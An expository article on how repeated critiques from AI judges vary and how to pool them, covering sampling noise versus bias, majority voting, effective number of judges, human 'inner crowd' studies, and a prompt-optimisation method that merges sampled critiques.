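# Pooling repeated AI critiques into one piece of feedback: summarising, filtering outliers and the comparison with ensembles

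## AI judges, their critiques and why these vary

Pooling AI critiques means asking a language model several times to criticise the same piece of work and combining the answers into one piece of feedback. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies and researchers now use these models to assess work as well as produce it, for example to mark an essay or to review a change to a program before it goes live. A model used this way is called a judge. A judge can produce different lists of complaints when run twice on the same essay, so the person or program acting on them needs a way to decide which complaints to believe.

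### What a judge returns

An AI judge can give a verdict, a score or a critique. A verdict is a choice from a short list, such as pass or fail, or which of two answers is better. A score is a number on a scale. A critique is a written account of what is wrong with the work and how to fix it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical instructions for scores and verdicts. For a score, the developer asks the judge to write out its reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10. For a verdict, the developer shows the judge two responses and allows only A, B or tie as the output.

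In many setups, the judge gives a critique and a verdict together. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common one, in which the judge takes each criterion in a separate call and writes a critique followed by true or false. Other setups put the verdict first or drop the critique. A model's earlier words become part of the input for its later ones, so a critique can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

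A judge's verdicts can also suggest a clearer difference than its scores do, because a judge that has to choose can name a winner in a near tie. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. The judges kept naming winners, although the scores they gave the paired answers differed on average by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale.

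A program can count verdicts and average scores, but critiques are harder to combine. Each critique contains several points, meaning separate claims or suggestions, such as "the thesis arrives too late" or "the date in the second paragraph is wrong". Two critiques may make the same point in different words and contradict each other on another, so there is no obvious way to average them.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

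Each run of a judge on a fixed input is a sample, and samples differ mainly because language models generate text by random sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the mechanism. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, it computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text.

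The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. If only two tokens compete, with scores of 2 and 1, their chances are about 73% and 27% at temperature 1, but 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. Small differences grow because each token depends on the earlier ones. Two critiques that open with "The structure" and "The evidence" will probably go on to discuss different things. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of only 20 tokens. In Yagubyan's experiment, about one verdict in seven differed from that judge's majority verdict on the same question.

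The order in which a judge sees two answers also affects its verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdicts much less often when the answers swapped places, though even strong judges showed some effect. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. This is weaker evidence because GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in each pair, and Yagubyan concedes that a bias towards its own writing might explain part of the result.

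Judges' verdicts also vary with the wording of their instructions. Yagubyan gave the judges two sets of instructions that meant the same thing, and the majority winner changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be chance, since 20 runs per majority are too few to settle a close case. Wording affects other tasks too. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, give the example of asking a model how many full stops a string of punctuation contains, where a trivial rephrasing can change the answer significantly.

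Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder always take the top-scoring token instead of sampling at random. This reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. At temperature zero, one of Yagubyan's two judges still gave mixed verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan attributes this to the provider's computing system. However, the main experiment also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, and if the temperature-zero runs did the same, order could account for some of the variation.

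The computing system can make a judge's critiques vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers up. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a judge's token scores. This usually makes no difference, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can alter which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word.

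Engineers can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that gives repeatable output, even above temperature zero if the user fixes the random seed, with an average slowdown of about 34%. But a repeatable critique can still contain a bad point, which will then recur every time the critique is rerun with the same seed.

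### Noise and bias

Suppose an essay deserves 5 out of 10, and an AI judge, sampled three times, scores it 6, 8 and 7. The scatter of these scores around their mean of 7 is noise, the part of the judge's error that changes from sample to sample. The mean is 2 points too high, and this is bias, the part of the error that stays the same. Averaging the three scores removes the scatter but not the bias, so the essay still gets a 7.

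The errors are 1, 3 and 2, and their squares average about 4.67. Of this, 4 comes from bias (the mean error, 2, squared) and 0.67 from noise. If these scores are typical of the judge, averaging n independent samples reduces the noise to 0.67/n but does not change the bias. Even an unlimited number of samples would therefore remove only a seventh of the squared error.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured the same split in models that ranked their own solutions to maths problems, coding problems and puzzles. For a pair made up of one correct and one incorrect solution, let p be the chance that the judge scores the incorrect one at least as high. Then

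p = p² + p(1 − p),

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance, or noise. A pair with p = 0.9 and a pair with p = 0.1 have the same variance, 0.09, because the judge is equally steady on both. The squared bias is 0.81 in one case and 0.01 in the other. As Buvanesh and colleagues paid for more rounds of scoring, the variance generally kept falling, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate by extrapolation that bias would end up as 91% to 99% of the ranking error. Both models were fairly small and were marking their own work, which is where one would expect a judge to share the author's blind spots, so the figures may be lower for a strong judge of someone else's work.

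Stronger judges have less bias, but they still have some. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested judges on answers with harmless padding added and found that the measured bias towards length fell from 0.547 for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to roughly 0.13 for the much more capable MiniMax.

Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends partly on the setup. A judge's preference for whichever answer comes first is a bias if the order stays fixed. If the developer shuffles the order for each sample, the same preference helps an answer in some runs and hurts it in others, so averaging largely cancels it. *CyclicJudge* (2026) applies this idea to judges by rotating several of them over the work, so that one judge's leniency offsets another's severity. However, its formula measures each judge against the panel's average, so it does not detect leniency that the whole panel shares.

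In written critiques, noise is a point that appears in one sample but not in the next. Bias might be a complaint that the judge makes about every essay, whether or not it applies. Bias might also mean that the judge never notices a certain kind of fault, so taking more samples won't reveal it.

### How a critique changes what happens next

Critiques matter most when something acts on them automatically. In the basic loop, a model produces work, a judge (often the same model) criticises it, the critique changes something, and the model tries again. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts such methods by when the feedback takes effect, which also determines how long the effect lasts.

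In the simplest case, the model uses the critique to revise its draft, and nothing carries over to the next task. A critique can also change the next action of an agent, a model that uses tools such as a search engine or a code runner. A coding agent, for example, writes a fix, runs the tests, criticises its fix in light of the error messages and tries another. If the agent stores the lesson in a memory, it will affect later tasks too. A critique can also change the prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task, and so alter every answer from then on. Lastly, it can change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the training method that *Critique-GRPO* (2025) describes, the model receives a question, its own failed answer and a written critique of that answer, and writes a better one.

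Revising in response to a critique can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counted both outcomes and found that revision kept correcting wrong answers over several rounds, while the damage to right answers stayed limited. But Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to critiques may learn to follow them whether or not they are right.

A critique used to change a prompt is usually called a "textual gradient". In ordinary machine learning, a gradient is a set of numbers showing which way to shift a model's weights to increase its error, and training moves them the opposite way. A prompt has no such numbers, so Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, used words instead. Their method, ProTeGi, shows a model the current prompt and some examples it got wrong, and asks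 for reasons for the failures. Those reasons are the textual gradient, and a second call rewrites the prompt to address them. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the idea from single prompts to whole systems of model calls and other software, passing criticism of the final result back to each part that contributed to it. In one object-counting test, a rewritten prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9%. *TextGrad* describes the calculus as a metaphor, and nothing guarantees that a step along a textual gradient reduces the error. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, ran TextGrad on algebra problems and found that the quality of the prompt varied widely from step to step.

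Pryzant and colleagues give an example of a single critique sending the loop in the wrong direction. The prompt told a model to detect jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules. The model missed a message that asked for common child-grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The critique described the prompt as "too narrowly focused on detecting jailbreak attacks", even though that was the whole task. The rewriting call used this critique to produce a new prompt that asked whether a message was related to child grooming, so the prompt no longer worked as a jailbreak detector.

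ProTeGi guards against this by never relying on one critique. In the main experiments, it generated four critiques for each group of four errors, used them to write new prompts, tested some of those prompts on examples with known answers and kept the best four. This works when the correct answers are known, but an essay or a research plan has no such answers, so pooling has to rely on agreement between the sampled critiques, which is a weaker signal.

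Pooling, in outline, goes through five stages:

1. Sample: run the judge several times on the same work and collect the critiques.
2. Match points: find the places where different critiques make the same point in different words.
3. Filter: decide what to do with the outliers, the points that appear in few of the critiques and may be either mistakes or good catches.
4. Merge: have an aggregator, which may be a fixed rule or a further model call as in the method called Monte Carlo Signal Aggregation, turn what remains into a single instruction, the directive.
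5. Act: use the directive to change the answer, the prompt, the weights or the agent's next step.

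## Voting and averaging over repeated verdicts

Machine-learning engineers often combine several imperfect models into an ensemble, taking a majority vote when the models choose between options and an average when they produce numbers. Sampling one AI judge several times is similar, except that the竞 repeated runs come from the same model. For verdicts and scores, the similarity is close enough that the same calculations can be used, but the results are less encouraging than the word "ensemble" suggests.

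### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is the main result about majority votes. An odd number of jurors choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each juror has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, so one juror's mistake gives no information about the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. The majority does worse than a single juror if p is below one half, and adding jurors lowers its accuracy further.

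The chance that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. With three jurors and p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right about 78% of the time.

Human juries rarely meet the independence condition, since jurors hear the same lawyers and talk to each other. Repeated samples of an AI judge on a fixed item are close to independent, because each run starts with no memory of the others and makes its own random draws. However, p, the chance that a single verdict is correct, varies from item to item. On items where the judge's most common verdict is wrong, the theorem implies that taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

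Suppose a judge is right with probability 0.7 on half the items and 0.4 on the other half. A single verdict is then right 55% of the time. The table shows how majority voting affects this judge's accuracy. The last column is for a judge that is right with probability 0.55 on every item.

| Samples per vote | Right where p = 0.7 | Right where p = 0.4 | Right overall | Right if p = 0.55 everywhere |
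|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 57% | 57% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 58% | 63% |
| 21 | 97% | 17% | 57% | 68% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 51% | 84% |

Eleven samples raise accuracy on the first half of the items from 70% to about 92%, but lower it on the second half from 40% to about 25%. The overall gain is about three percentage points. Eleven is the best number of samples for this judge. With more, the further losses on the second half exceed the further gains on the first, and overall accuracy falls towards 50%. A developer who knew only the judge's average accuracy and applied Condorcet's theorem to it would expect 101 samples to give 84% accuracy, when they would actually give 51%.

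Repeated samples therefore converge on the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. In the long run, the accuracy of the vote equals the share of items on which the judge is right more than half the time. A developer can estimate that share by running the judge repeatedly on items whose answers are known. If the judge is usually right on 80% of the items, but its verdicts vary so much that single ones are right only 65% of the time, voting is worth the extra runs. If the two figures are close, voting improves accuracy very little.

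### Averages and the effective number of votes

For scores, the useful quantity is the variance of the average. Suppose J judges score the same essay. Each score has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², so

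variance of the mean = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ).

The average of J judges' scores has variance (1 − ρ)σ²/J + ρσ², where σ² is the variance of each judge's error and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance is σ²/J, which keeps shrinking as judges are added. If ρ is above zero, adding judges shrinks only the first term, so the variance approaches ρσ².

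Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula for panels of AI judges and restate it as an effective number of votes:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

A panel's effective size is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. If the correlation between judges, ρ, is 0.3, a panel of 11 is equivalent to 2.75 independent judges, and adding more judges can never raise that above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Statisticians have long made the same kind of correction for surveys that interview clusters of similar people.

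The formula also applies to repeated runs of one judge, provided ρ describes errors across many items. The judge's bias on each item is the same in every run, so errors from different runs are correlated across items. The correlation ρ is the share of error variance that comes from bias. If that share is 60%, even unlimited runs are equivalent to only about 1.7 (1/0.6) independent scores.

In the voting example above, ρ is 1/11, because differences between the two kinds of item account for 0.0225 of the total variance of 0.2475. By the formula, 11 votes count as about 5.8 independent votes and 101 count as about 10, yet the majority was right less often with 101 votes than with 11. The effective number measures how much an average scatters, not how often a majority is right, so a developer who treats it as a guide to accuracy can be badly misled.

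The level of disagreement within a panel can be a misleading guide to the accuracy of its average score. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part c that the whole panel shares and a part u that belongs to that judge alone. For a panel of J judges, the variance of the average is then Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the expected disagreement is ((J − 1)/J)Var(u), which doesn't include the shared error. Scores can therefore cluster tightly because all the judges make the same mistake, and the average can be very accurate even when the judges disagree widely.

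They also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can recover the part of the error that all the judges share. If every judge marks an essay two points too high, the scores are identical to those that accurate judges would give an essay two points better. Recovering the shared error requires outside evidence, such as a known answer or a pass/fail test of the work.

### How many votes settle a verdict

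Yagubyan's experiment also shows how quickly repeated votes converge. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each gave 50 verdicts on each of 29 tasks. The flip rate, which is the share of runs on a task that disagree with the judge's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%.

The flip rate varied widely around that average. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge never changed its verdict on eight to ten of the tasks. But the rate exceeded 20% on eight tasks per judge, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning task. A rate that high is possible only because the judges could also call a tie. Flips were rare on factual questions and common in coding, writing and reasoning, although there were too few tasks of each type to be sure of the pattern.

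Yagubyan tested how many votes are enough by simulating smaller votes. Each simulation drew K of the 50 verdicts at random, 500 times for each K, and counted how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. Three matched about 90% of the time, and it took 11 to reach 95%. The results again differed between the two groups of tasks. Three votes were enough for 95% on the 14 steadier tasks, but the 15 less steady ones needed 15 votes to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50.

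The experiment measured how often verdicts matched the judge's own 50-run verdict. Yagubyan describes the misses as "incorrect" outcomes and estimates that a 100-question benchmark with single verdicts would contain 13.6 of them, but the experiment did not compare any verdict with a right answer. Many of these pairs may not have one, since Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. Taking 11 votes therefore makes the verdict more repeatable, but whether it makes the verdict more accurate depends on how often the judge's usual opinion is right, which the experiment could not show.

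On the hardest tasks, even the 50-run verdict can change when the whole set of runs is repeated. A judge that picks answer A in 55% of its runs will produce a majority for B in about a quarter of 51-run votes. Because such a judge only slightly favours one answer, reporting the split (say, 28 to 23) is more informative than reporting the winner.

The two judges' final verdicts give some idea of how much error remains after voting. After 50 votes each, their majorities agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks. On the other seven, at most one judge can have been right, and more runs of the same two models probably wouldn't change that. In three of these, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, so some of the disagreement is about how large a difference has to be to count.

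Scores were noisy too. When a judge scored the same answer repeatedly on the ten-point scale, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, which Yagubyan converts into a margin of error of ±1.2 points for a single score. Averaging 11 scores cuts this to about ±0.35, which is still too coarse for answers this closely matched. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about 22 scores of each answer to detect one judge's average gap of 0.36 points, and about 77 to detect the other judge's gap of 0.19.

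Setting the temperature to zero also makes verdicts more repeatable, and takes less compute than voting over repeated runs. It lowered the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But it makes a judge more consistent without giving it any more information, and always taking the top-scoring token can lead to a verdict that would have lost a vote at a higher temperature. Yagubyan nevertheless recommends at least ten runs at temperature zero as a minimum standard. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence, because the curve behind that number comes from runs at temperature 1, and at temperature zero most of the ten runs would be identical.

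### Spending a budget of samples

Giving every item the same number of samples is wasteful, because some items settle after one run and others need dozens. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes a better allocation for scores. If item i has score variance σᵢ² and receives nᵢ samples, its average score has variance σᵢ²/nᵢ. The method gives the next sample to the item with the largest σᵢ²/nᵢ. Repeating this evens out the values, so each item's share of the budget ends up proportional to its variance.

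Suppose three essays have scores with variances of 1, 1 and 4, and the budget is 18 samples. An even split gives each essay six samples, and the noisiest essay's average then has a variance of 4/6, or 0.67. Splitting the samples in proportion to variance gives the essays 3, 3 and 12, and every average has a variance of 0.33. An even split would need 36 samples to do as well. The reduction in samples depends on how far the highest variance exceeds the average variance, and there is none if all the items are equally noisy.

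In practice the variances are not known beforehand, so Saha and colleagues first sample every item a fixed number of times and estimate its variance from those scores. They then apply the rule with a deliberately high estimate. Otherwise, if an item's first few scores happened to agree, its estimated variance would be close to zero and the item would rarely be sampled again.

A simulation tested the adaptive method on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a public collection of model answers with human ratings. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, scored every answer 30 times on each of four qualities, and the simulation drew its samples from those scores. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, the worst error was 0.413 points with 50,000 evenly spread samples and 0.291 with 100,000. With the adaptive method, it was 0.265 with 50,000 samples.

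Saha and colleagues conclude that their adaptive method needs roughly half as many samples as the even split, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. With half the samples, the method matched or beat the even split in four of the eight combinations of model and quality, and fell somewhat short in the other four. It also needs a long warm-up, about 20 samples per answer in these tests. With about half that, its progress stalled, and the even split was on course to overtake it. The method therefore suits large evaluations in which each item gets dozens of samples, but not an essay that gets only five critiques, since the warm-up would use them all.

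The analysis assumes that a judge's scores scatter around the true score without bias, and the experiment used the average of the judge's own stored ratings as the "true" score. Correlation with human ratings did rise as the budget grew, as one would expect if noise had been hiding reasonable judgments. But variance is a poor guide to which items a judge gets wrong. An item on which the judge gives the wrong verdict 95% of the time has low variance, so it gets few extra samples. In the earlier voting example, the rule would send slightly more samples to the items with p = 0.4, where the variance p(1 − p) is 0.24, than to those with p = 0.7, where it is 0.21. Extra votes make the majority verdict worse on the p = 0.4 items.

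### Asking one person twice

Averaging many people's guesses is a well-established way to get an accurate estimate. At a livestock fair in 1906, the scientist Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox, and their mean was within a pound of the true 1,198. Well before AI judges existed, psychologists also studied the less obvious question of whether one person can get some of this benefit by guessing repeatedly.

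In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports that when people guessed again immediately, the mean squared error was 555 for the first guess and 508 for the average of the two, about 8% lower. When people guessed again three weeks later, averaging reduced the error from 542 to 447, or about 18%.

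If the errors of the two guesses had been unrelated, averaging would have roughly halved the squared error. Under the variance formula, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 between immediate guesses and 0.55 between guesses three weeks apart, counting a person's consistent errors as part of the correlation. Two guesses from one person were therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent guesses, or 1.3 after the delay.

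Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment in a preregistered study. Averaging again helped, by about 8% for immediate guesses and 10% for delayed ones, but the advantage of waiting was no longer clear. It almost disappeared when the average was compared with the first guess, but remained when the average was compared with the second guess, which was usually worse.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make the second guess more different from the first. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. Half later simply guessed again. The others were told to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again on that basis. Herzog and Hertwig call this "dialectical bootstrapping". Averaging the first guess with a plain second guess reduced the typical error by 0.3%, with a dialectical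 second guess by 4.1%, and with another student's first guess by 7.1%.

Their explanation is that averaging helps most when two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no better than picking one of the two at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is closer to the truth than either guess. Plain repeated guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth in 7.9% of cases, dialectical ones in 13.6%, and guesses by two different students in 17.6%.

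Later studies have given the special instructions less support. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, reanalysed the data with other measures of accuracy and found that the instructions made no difference. They argued that much of the original gap arose because students without the instructions often repeated their first answer, perhaps because they knew that they could not improve on it. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, had 285 people estimate facts about animals, such as lifespan and brain weight. The dialectical instructions did no better than plain repetition on average across all participants, but did better when the analysis excluded the most extreme fifth at each end. In all six versions of the experiment, averaging with another person's guess had an advantage over averaging with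 one's own second guess. The other person's guess was more useful in about half the comparisons, and one's own second guess in about 43%.

The largest body of evidence comes from a Dutch casino chain that invited visitors to guess the number of objects in a giant plastic champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses from three years of this contest. They treat each guess (on a logarithmic scale) as the truth plus an error with three parts: a bias μ that the whole population shares, a personal bias with variance τ², and random noise with variance σ². The expected squared error is then

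- μ² + τ² + σ²/t for the average of t guesses by one person,
- μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T for the average of one guess each from T people.

Setting these equal and letting t grow without limit gives T = 1 + σ²/τ². In the casino data, personal bias had about twice the variance of noise, so averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.5 people. Keeping the guesses in the order people made them, which also counts any learning, raised this figure to between 1.6 and 2.1. Averaging over more people also has a limit, because it doesn't remove μ. In 2015, the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses was 41,278 casino chips, but the glass held 22,186.

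AI judges seem to follow the same pattern, possibly in a more extreme form. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items ten times on each of several measures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ten scores for an item had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure. When a panel of three judges from different companies each scored the same item once, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221. Putting these figures into the casino formula suggests that unlimited runs of one judge are worth only about 1.1 to 1.2 judges from the panel. This rough estimate probably understates the value of repetition, because the study ran GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, which leaves less noise for averaging to remove.

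The human research has one exception. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) describes a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop asked people to rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, with some people repeating the task up to 50 times. Averaging one person's rankings improved accuracy as much as averaging different people's. Because the weights looked the same, nobody could remember and repeat an earlier ranking.

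An AI judge that starts each run afresh also has no memory of its earlier answers, which removes one reason why people's repeated guesses resemble each other. But the runs still share the same training and instructions. The rankings in Stroop's task relied on a sense of touch that presumably errs in both directions, so they shared little bias. In contrast, if a judge checking an essay for historical errors has a date wrong, it will probably have it wrong in every run.

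### Why critiques have no average

These formulas don't apply directly to written critiques, which contain neither quantities to add together nor a fixed list of options to vote on. If an AI recommends opening with the thesis in one critique and with an anecdote in another, no midpoint between the two would count as advice. In their 2014 review, Herzog and Hertwig list as an open question whether the benefits of averaging one's own opinions extend to judgements that are not quantities.

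One way to pool critiques by voting is to turn each point into a yes-or-no question and count the critiques that make it. Somebody first has to decide which sentences make the same point, and the count depends on that decision. "The second section drags" and "cut the digression on tariffs" could be one point with two votes or two points with one vote each.

It is also hard to count silence as a vote. A judge that picks answer A rejects answer B, but a judge that doesn't mention a wrong date may have checked the date and accepted it, missed it, or thought other problems more important. Treating silence as a vote against the point sets a very high bar. Suppose a judge notices a real error in 30% of its runs. Out of 11 critiques, at least one will mention the error about 98% of the time, but a majority will mention it only about 8% of the time. Condorcet's theorem supports trusting the majority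 only when each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, and here each is right only 30% of the time.

Voting point by point can produce inconsistent feedback even when points are matched perfectly and every sample addresses every point. Suppose three samples review a paper. The first finds the data and analysis sound, so it accepts the conclusion. The second finds the data sound but the analysis flawed, so it rejects the conclusion. The third finds the analysis sound but the data flawed, and also rejects the conclusion. By two votes to one, the data are sound, the analysis is sound and the conclusion fails. The pooled feedback would therefore reject the conclusion without identifying a flaw for the author to fix.

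## Merging sampled critiques with a summarising model

A developer can pass all the sampled critiques to one more model call and ask for a single piece of advice, instead of counting votes for each point. This summarising model has to match points across critiques, settle contradictions and decide what to leave out, tasks that are hard to reduce to fixed rules. Monte Carlo Signal Aggregation works this way and is named after Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by repeated random sampling.

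Davari, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, present the method as a way to emphasise consistent advice "while filtering out outliers". In an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Prompt Optimization* (2025), they called the same step "feedback diversification" and compared it to peer review, where several opinions together bring out the most valuable points. The experiments described below come from the earlier version.

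### How the method works

The method improves a prompt for a task with known answers. Each round has six steps:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of training examples.
2. Compare the answers with the correct ones, and separate the failures from the successes.
3. Show a model the prompt and the failures, and ask what to change in the prompt. Do this K times with the same input.
4. Give the K critiques to a summarising model, which merges them into one directive.
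5. Ask a model to rewrite the prompt in line with the directive.
6. Score the new prompt on separate validation examples, and let a search procedure choose which prompt to work on next.

In symbols, let p be the prompt, B the batch and F the failures in it. Write J for the judge, A for the aggregator and U for the call that rewrites the prompt. Then

- gₖ ~ J(p, F), for k = 1, …, K
- d = A(g₁, …, g_K)
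- p′ ~ U(p, B, d)

where "~" marks a random draw, the gₖ are the critiques, d is the directive and p′ is the new prompt. The second line looks like an average, but A is itself a call to a language model, and nothing guarantees that d falls in the middle of the critiques or even that it reflects all of them.

Davari and colleagues search with PromptAgent, an existing method that builds a tree of prompts. Each branch is a rewrite of the prompt it grew from, and the search keeps returning to branches that score well. Their baseline is unmodified PromptAgent.

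Textual gradients usually come from failures alone. A rewrite that fixes one failure can therefore delete an instruction that was producing right answers elsewhere, because no critique mentioned it. Davari and colleagues add a companion signal from the successes, S. A model looks at the prompt and the examples it handled correctly, and names the parts of the prompt worth keeping. The method can sample and merge this signal in the same way:

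- sₖ ~ J⁺(p, S), for k = 1, …, K
- d⁺ = A(s₁, …, s_K)
- p′ ~ U(p, B, d, d⁺)

The 2025 version calls this "positive reinforcement", while the 2026 version calls it a textual regulariser, after the techniques that stop a model from fitting its examples too closely in ordinary training.

A success is ambiguous evidence about a prompt, since the model might have answered correctly without the instruction that gets the credit. Davari and colleagues found that adding the success signal at the very start or after one round lowered accuracy on all five of their tasks, while adding it after three or four rounds worked best. Their explanation is that an early prompt contains little worth protecting, so the signal mostly blocks useful changes.

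The wording of the aggregator's instructions could matter just as much. "List every distinct point" and "keep only the points that recur" would turn the same critiques into different directives. The 2025 appendix prints the task prompts before and after optimisation but not the instructions for the summarising model, so readers have to look for them in the released code.

### Six critiques of one prompt

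Suppose a shop uses the prompt "Sort each customer email into refund, delivery or other. Answer with one word." In one batch, the model gets four emails wrong. Three customers want their money back because a parcel never arrived, and the model answers "delivery" when the right answer is "refund". The fourth customer asks for a refund in Spanish, and the model answers "other". Six runs of the judge might give these critiques:

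1. The prompt doesn't cover emails that raise two issues. Tell the model to go by what the customer is asking for.
2. Missing parcels distract the model. Add a rule that the customer's request decides the category.
3. Refund and delivery overlap. State that any email asking for money back is a refund.
4. The model seems to pick the first topic in the email. Tell it to look for the request instead.
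5. The model should sort by the original problem, since the missing parcel caused the complaint. Put that in the prompt.
6. One of the failures is in Spanish. Say that the categories apply to emails in any language.

Critiques 1 to 4 make the same point, critique 5 contradicts it, and critique 6 raises a point that none of the others do. A good merge might produce this directive: "When an email raises more than one issue, choose the category that matches what the customer is asking for. An email that asks for money back is a refund, even if a missing parcel is the reason."

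The merge rightly drops critique 5, which would have written the model's mistake into the prompt. It also drops critique 6, which was correct, so the new prompt will probably go on mislabelling Spanish emails. Each point appeared in only one of the six critiques, so the aggregator can't tell from the count which one is correct.

The second sentence of the directive comes from critique 3, the only one that states the rule so concretely. A vaguer summary might have been "Consider the customer's overall intent carefully", which agrees with all four critiques but would change very little. The successes in the batch might also yield the directive "Keep the instruction to answer with one word", which protects the format during the rewrite.

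### Results with six critiques

Davari and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5-turbo on five tasks. These were judging whether someone caused or intended an outcome (Causal Judgment), naming a shape from the code that draws it (Geometric Shapes), answering questions about a small table (Penguins), judging how similar two biomedical sentences are (Biosses), and deciding whether one statement follows from another (CommitmentBank). Every run started from a very short prompt and lasted up to 15 rounds, with K = 6.

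The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Task (test questions) | Starting prompt | PromptAgent alone | With aggregation | With success signal | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Judgment (100) | 56.5 | 58.6 (3.98) | 60.8 (2.38) | 63.6 (2.62) | 64.4 (2.16) |
| Geometric Shapes (200) | 32.7 | 52.1 (4.94) | 57.8 (3.15) | 61.6 (4.18) | 63.3 (1.16) |
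| Penguins (79) | 60.5 | 65.1 (4.96) | 66.1 (2.42) | 66.9 (3.97) | 68.6 (1.87) |
| Biosses (40) | 25.2 | 62.5 (4.19) | 67.0 (2.92) | 68.2 (3.02) | 70.4 (2.02) |
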